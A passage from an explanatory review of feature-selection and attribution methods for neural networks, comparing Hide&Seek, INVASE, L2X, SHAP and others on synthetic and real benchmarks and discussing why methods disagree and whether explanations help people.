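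Under the Syn2 rule, Hide&Seek made better predictions than INVASE but selected worse features. It ranked a random customer with label 1 above a random customer with label 0 in 88.5% of cases, compared with 86.3% for INVASE. On the real labels, which record who defaulted, the figures were 77.0% for Hide&Seek, 77.1% for INVASE and 75.6% for REAL-X, but nobody knows which features were the right ones to select.

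### How far can these results be trusted?

Ellinson and colleagues invented Hide&Seek, and they chose the conditions of the test. Some of those conditions matter a great deal.

The amount of training data affects how the methods compare. In a single run with a million training examples, L2X's TPR rose from 30% to 100% on Syn1 and from 44% to 83% on Syn4. Its poor results in the main comparison therefore reflect how much data it needs more than what it can learn.

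More data also raised SHAP's TPR on Syn1 from 64% to 98%, but on Syn4 it stayed at about 70%. The XGBoost model that SHAP was explaining had probably not learned the product X₁X₂ from 10,000 examples, which would make the original score the model's failure rather than SHAP's. Ellinson and colleagues used XGBoost because the tree version of SHAP worked better on these data than KernelSHAP, so their results do not measure how well SHAP explains neural networks.

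SHAP, LIME and L2X selected a fixed number of features. This was a disadvantage on Syn4, where they had to select five even when only three were relevant. When SHAP selected three instead, its FDR fell only from 38% to 34%, and its TPR fell to 46%. On Syn1, Syn2, Syn3 and Syn6, the methods had an advantage because the number was set correctly in advance.

INVASE's results depend heavily on the penalty λ. When Ellinson and colleagues added 89 irrelevant features, INVASE had an F1 score of 0 on Syn1 with the λ that looked best for prediction, and 100 with a λ half as large. A user who didn't already know which features were relevant could not have known to choose the smaller λ. On Syn6, INVASE scored 84 or 85, depending on λ, while Hide&Seek scored 70.

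L2X did much better in its own paper, where it had the best results of six methods on data with a switch. Chen and colleagues trained it to explain a neural network, so it learned from the network's output probabilities, which carry more information than labels of 0 or 1. It was also easier to tell which way their switch was set, because its values clustered around −3 and 3 instead of around 0.

The tests also used a more forgiving measure, the median rank of the relevant features. With five relevant features out of ten, the best possible median is 3. But if a method ranks the other four relevant features first and the switch last, the ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the median is still 3. L2X could therefore get a perfect score while leaving out the switch every time.

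Another difficulty is that a network may not use the features that generated the data. Chen and colleagues assumed that their network used them because it made few errors. This assumption is reasonable when the features are independent, but a network trained on data with the copied bit d could use d in place of a without making more errors. An explanation that correctly named d would then be counted as wrong.

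Even when the network has learned the rule, the answer key may not match what a method measures. In Syn2, X₃² averages 1, so when an input has X₃ = 1, the feature contributes exactly its average amount to U and its correct Shapley value is zero. The answer key still lists X₃ as relevant, so SHAP loses a point for leaving it out.

### Benchmarks from other researchers

*How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?* (Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, 2023) compares 20 methods on five synthetic datasets, most of which have two to seven relevant features. In one dataset, the label is 1 for points that lie on a ring. In another, it depends on whether two features fall on the same side of 0.5. The paper keeps the number of examples at 1,000 and adds irrelevant features, up to 2,048 features in total, then checks how many of each method's top-ranked features are relevant.

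The best methods were the tree version of SHAP, LassoNet and mRMR. LassoNet is a neural network with a lasso penalty on its inputs, while mRMR uses no network and selects features that are informative about the label but not about each other. Most methods based on neural networks failed when only a small minority of the features were relevant. With so few examples, the networks may often have failed to learn the rule, so the results are better evidence about training and explaining a network together than about the explanation methods alone. The benchmark also combined the scores from many inputs into one ranking and did not test local selections.

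In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues test explanations on features they generate using the network itself, so they don't need to know what it has learned. They start with an image of random noise and optimise one patch until it activates a chosen class. They then optimise another patch until adding or removing it leaves the output for that class almost unchanged. An explanation for the class should assign no importance to this second patch.

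One test measured how much credit each method gave to a feature that did not affect the prediction, relative to the total credit and averaged over 1,000 generated images. Extremal Perturbations, which searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, did best with 0.05. Grad-CAM, which uses the activations of a network's deeper layers, scored 0.14, Integrated Gradients 0.53 and DeepSHAP 1.03. DeepSHAP is a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, so a method derived from Shapley values can in practice violate the null player axiom, which requires that such a feature receive no credit.

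When an image contained two patches that were each enough for the prediction, Extremal Perturbations usually highlighted only one. Khakzar and colleagues consider this a flaw because they want equivalent features to share the credit, but highlighting only one is the right choice for someone who wants a short selection.

On ordinary images, where no correct explanation is known, which method scores best depends on the measure. In *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) applied 14 quality measures to many methods on eight datasets. Different measures seemed to capture different properties, and results on one dataset often did not carry over to another. DeepSHAP did not always beat DeepLIFT, which takes less computation. Gevaert and colleagues advise users to benchmark methods on their own data and model before choosing one.

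*Playing the network backward* (2026) also found that the comparison between methods depends on the test. LIME scored 0.926 on the pointing game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object, while plain gradients scored 0.556. The two nearly tied, at 6.37 and 6.33, on a test that removes the top pixels and measures the effect on the output. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that explanations of larger networks were not consistently better at locating the object. Location scores in both papers can mislead, because a network may rely on the background, and an accurate explanation would then highlight pixels outside the object.

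New benchmarks still tend to come with new methods. *Playing the network backward* compares older methods with its own, and so does *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which introduces a controlled benchmark for tabular data. *AGOP-IxG* takes the absolute value of every score before comparing methods, so evidence against a class counts the same as evidence for it. In the three-bit example, bit b's score of −0.1 would become 0.1.

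*Is Interpretable Machine Learning Effective at Feature Selection for Neural Learning-to-Rank?* (Lyu, Roy and colleagues, 2024) tested selectors more independently, although it included one new variant. The researchers trained networks to rank documents by their relevance to a search query. The table shows the quality of the top ten results on two large datasets, where 100 would be a perfect ranking, and the average number of features selected.

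| Method | Web30k: quality | Web30k: features | Yahoo: quality | Yahoo: features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with all features | 47.7 | 136 | 76.9 | 699 |
| TabNet | 49.2 | 8 | 77.7 | 6 |
| L2X, one selection for all documents | 44.4 | 13 | 74.0 | 6 |
| L2X | 39.7 | 13 | 73.2 | 6 |
| INVASE | 22.1 | 0 | 57.8 | 0 |

INVASE selected no features on either dataset, despite its strong results on synthetic data. L2X did worse than Lyu and colleagues' simplified version of it, which makes the same selection for every document. They suggest that a single selection generalises better to new data.

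TabNet's seemingly remarkable result is hard to interpret because TabNet uses its own kind of network. It was also among the methods that leaked in the tests by Oosterhuis and colleagues, so part of its success here may come from encoding.

### How often do methods disagree?

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanations. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most looked at the top five to ten features and paid little attention to the exact scores.

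Krishna and colleagues therefore measured the overlap between the top features:

feature agreement = features in both top-k lists / k.

The test compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods. One measure, rank agreement, is stricter than counting every feature that two methods' lists share, because it counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists.

On short news texts, rank agreement over the top 11 features was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On a table of criminal defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Feature agreement was higher on the defendant data than on the news texts, but any two lists of the top five features out of seven must share at least three. The methods disagreed at least as much about a neural network as about logistic regression.

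For photographs, agreement between methods depended most on the size of the unit they scored. LIME and KernelSHAP both scored large regions and had a feature agreement of 0.95. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and the correlation between their rankings was 0.001.

The methods can also agree on real data. Ellinson and colleagues applied six methods to 100 genes from 572 breast tumours. Hide&Seek, INVASE, REAL-X and SHAP all ranked the same two genes highest, ESR1 and CCNB2, both of which earlier research had linked to breast cancer. L2X ranked neither gene in its top ten.

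### Why do they disagree?

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that much of the disagreement comes from different baselines. Methods can give different values for the same feature and all be correct, because they measure different things. In a network that adds up its features, for example, a feature whose average and current value are both 2 has a gradient of 1, because the output rises by 1 when the feature does. The feature contributes 2 compared with a baseline of zero, and nothing compared with the average input.

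The three-bit example shows how this affects selection. For the input a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, here are the exact Shapley values with two different baselines:

| Baseline (a, b, c) | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

The two features with the largest absolute scores are a and c with one baseline, and a and b with the other. The feature agreement is therefore only 0.5, even though the network, the input and the formula are the same.

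To test their explanation, Koenen and Wright trained hundreds of networks on data where the true effect of every feature was known. They checked whether each method's scores rose and fell with the true effects, a measure that ignores differences in baseline and scale. Plain gradients did badly, but Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the approximations of SHAP agreed well with the true effects and with one another, as long as the features had been standardised.

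The ranking changed when the methods had to pick out the ten relevant features among 20. Plain gradients were almost perfect for linear effects, and DeepSHAP was the most reliable method overall. But DeepSHAP also gave a lot of credit to irrelevant patches in the test by Khakzar and colleagues, so success on simple tables is weak evidence of how a method will do on images. The simulations had no correlated features and no interactions, and therefore no switch features. Baselines are probably a smaller part of the explanation when these are present.

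Methods can also disagree for reasons unrelated to baselines. Sarpong and Commey note that LIME and KernelSHAP can differ simply because they weight the masked inputs differently. Averaging the explanations would not resolve such differences, because the explanations are not noisy estimates of the same quantity.

### Do explanations help people?

An explanation can be correct and still not help its reader. A direct test of whether it helps would show the selected features to only one of two groups, then ask both to predict the network's output for new inputs or to spot its mistakes. The tests with L2X's readers and REAL-X's radiologists included neither task.

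Krishna and colleagues studied how people choose between conflicting explanations. They showed 25 people, about half from universities and half from companies, five pairs of explanations each for predictions about defendants. In 68% of cases, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option. In 86% of responses about how they resolved disagreements, participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know what to do. The study did not measure whether their choices were right.

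Krishna and colleagues also cite two discouraging results. Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists poorly understood popular explanation tools and could not use them effectively to find faults in models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that supposedly interpretable models can make people worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes. The second study concerned models meant to be understandable in themselves, not features selected to explain a neural network, but it is a reason to test whether a short explanation improves people's judgement before relying on it to do so.
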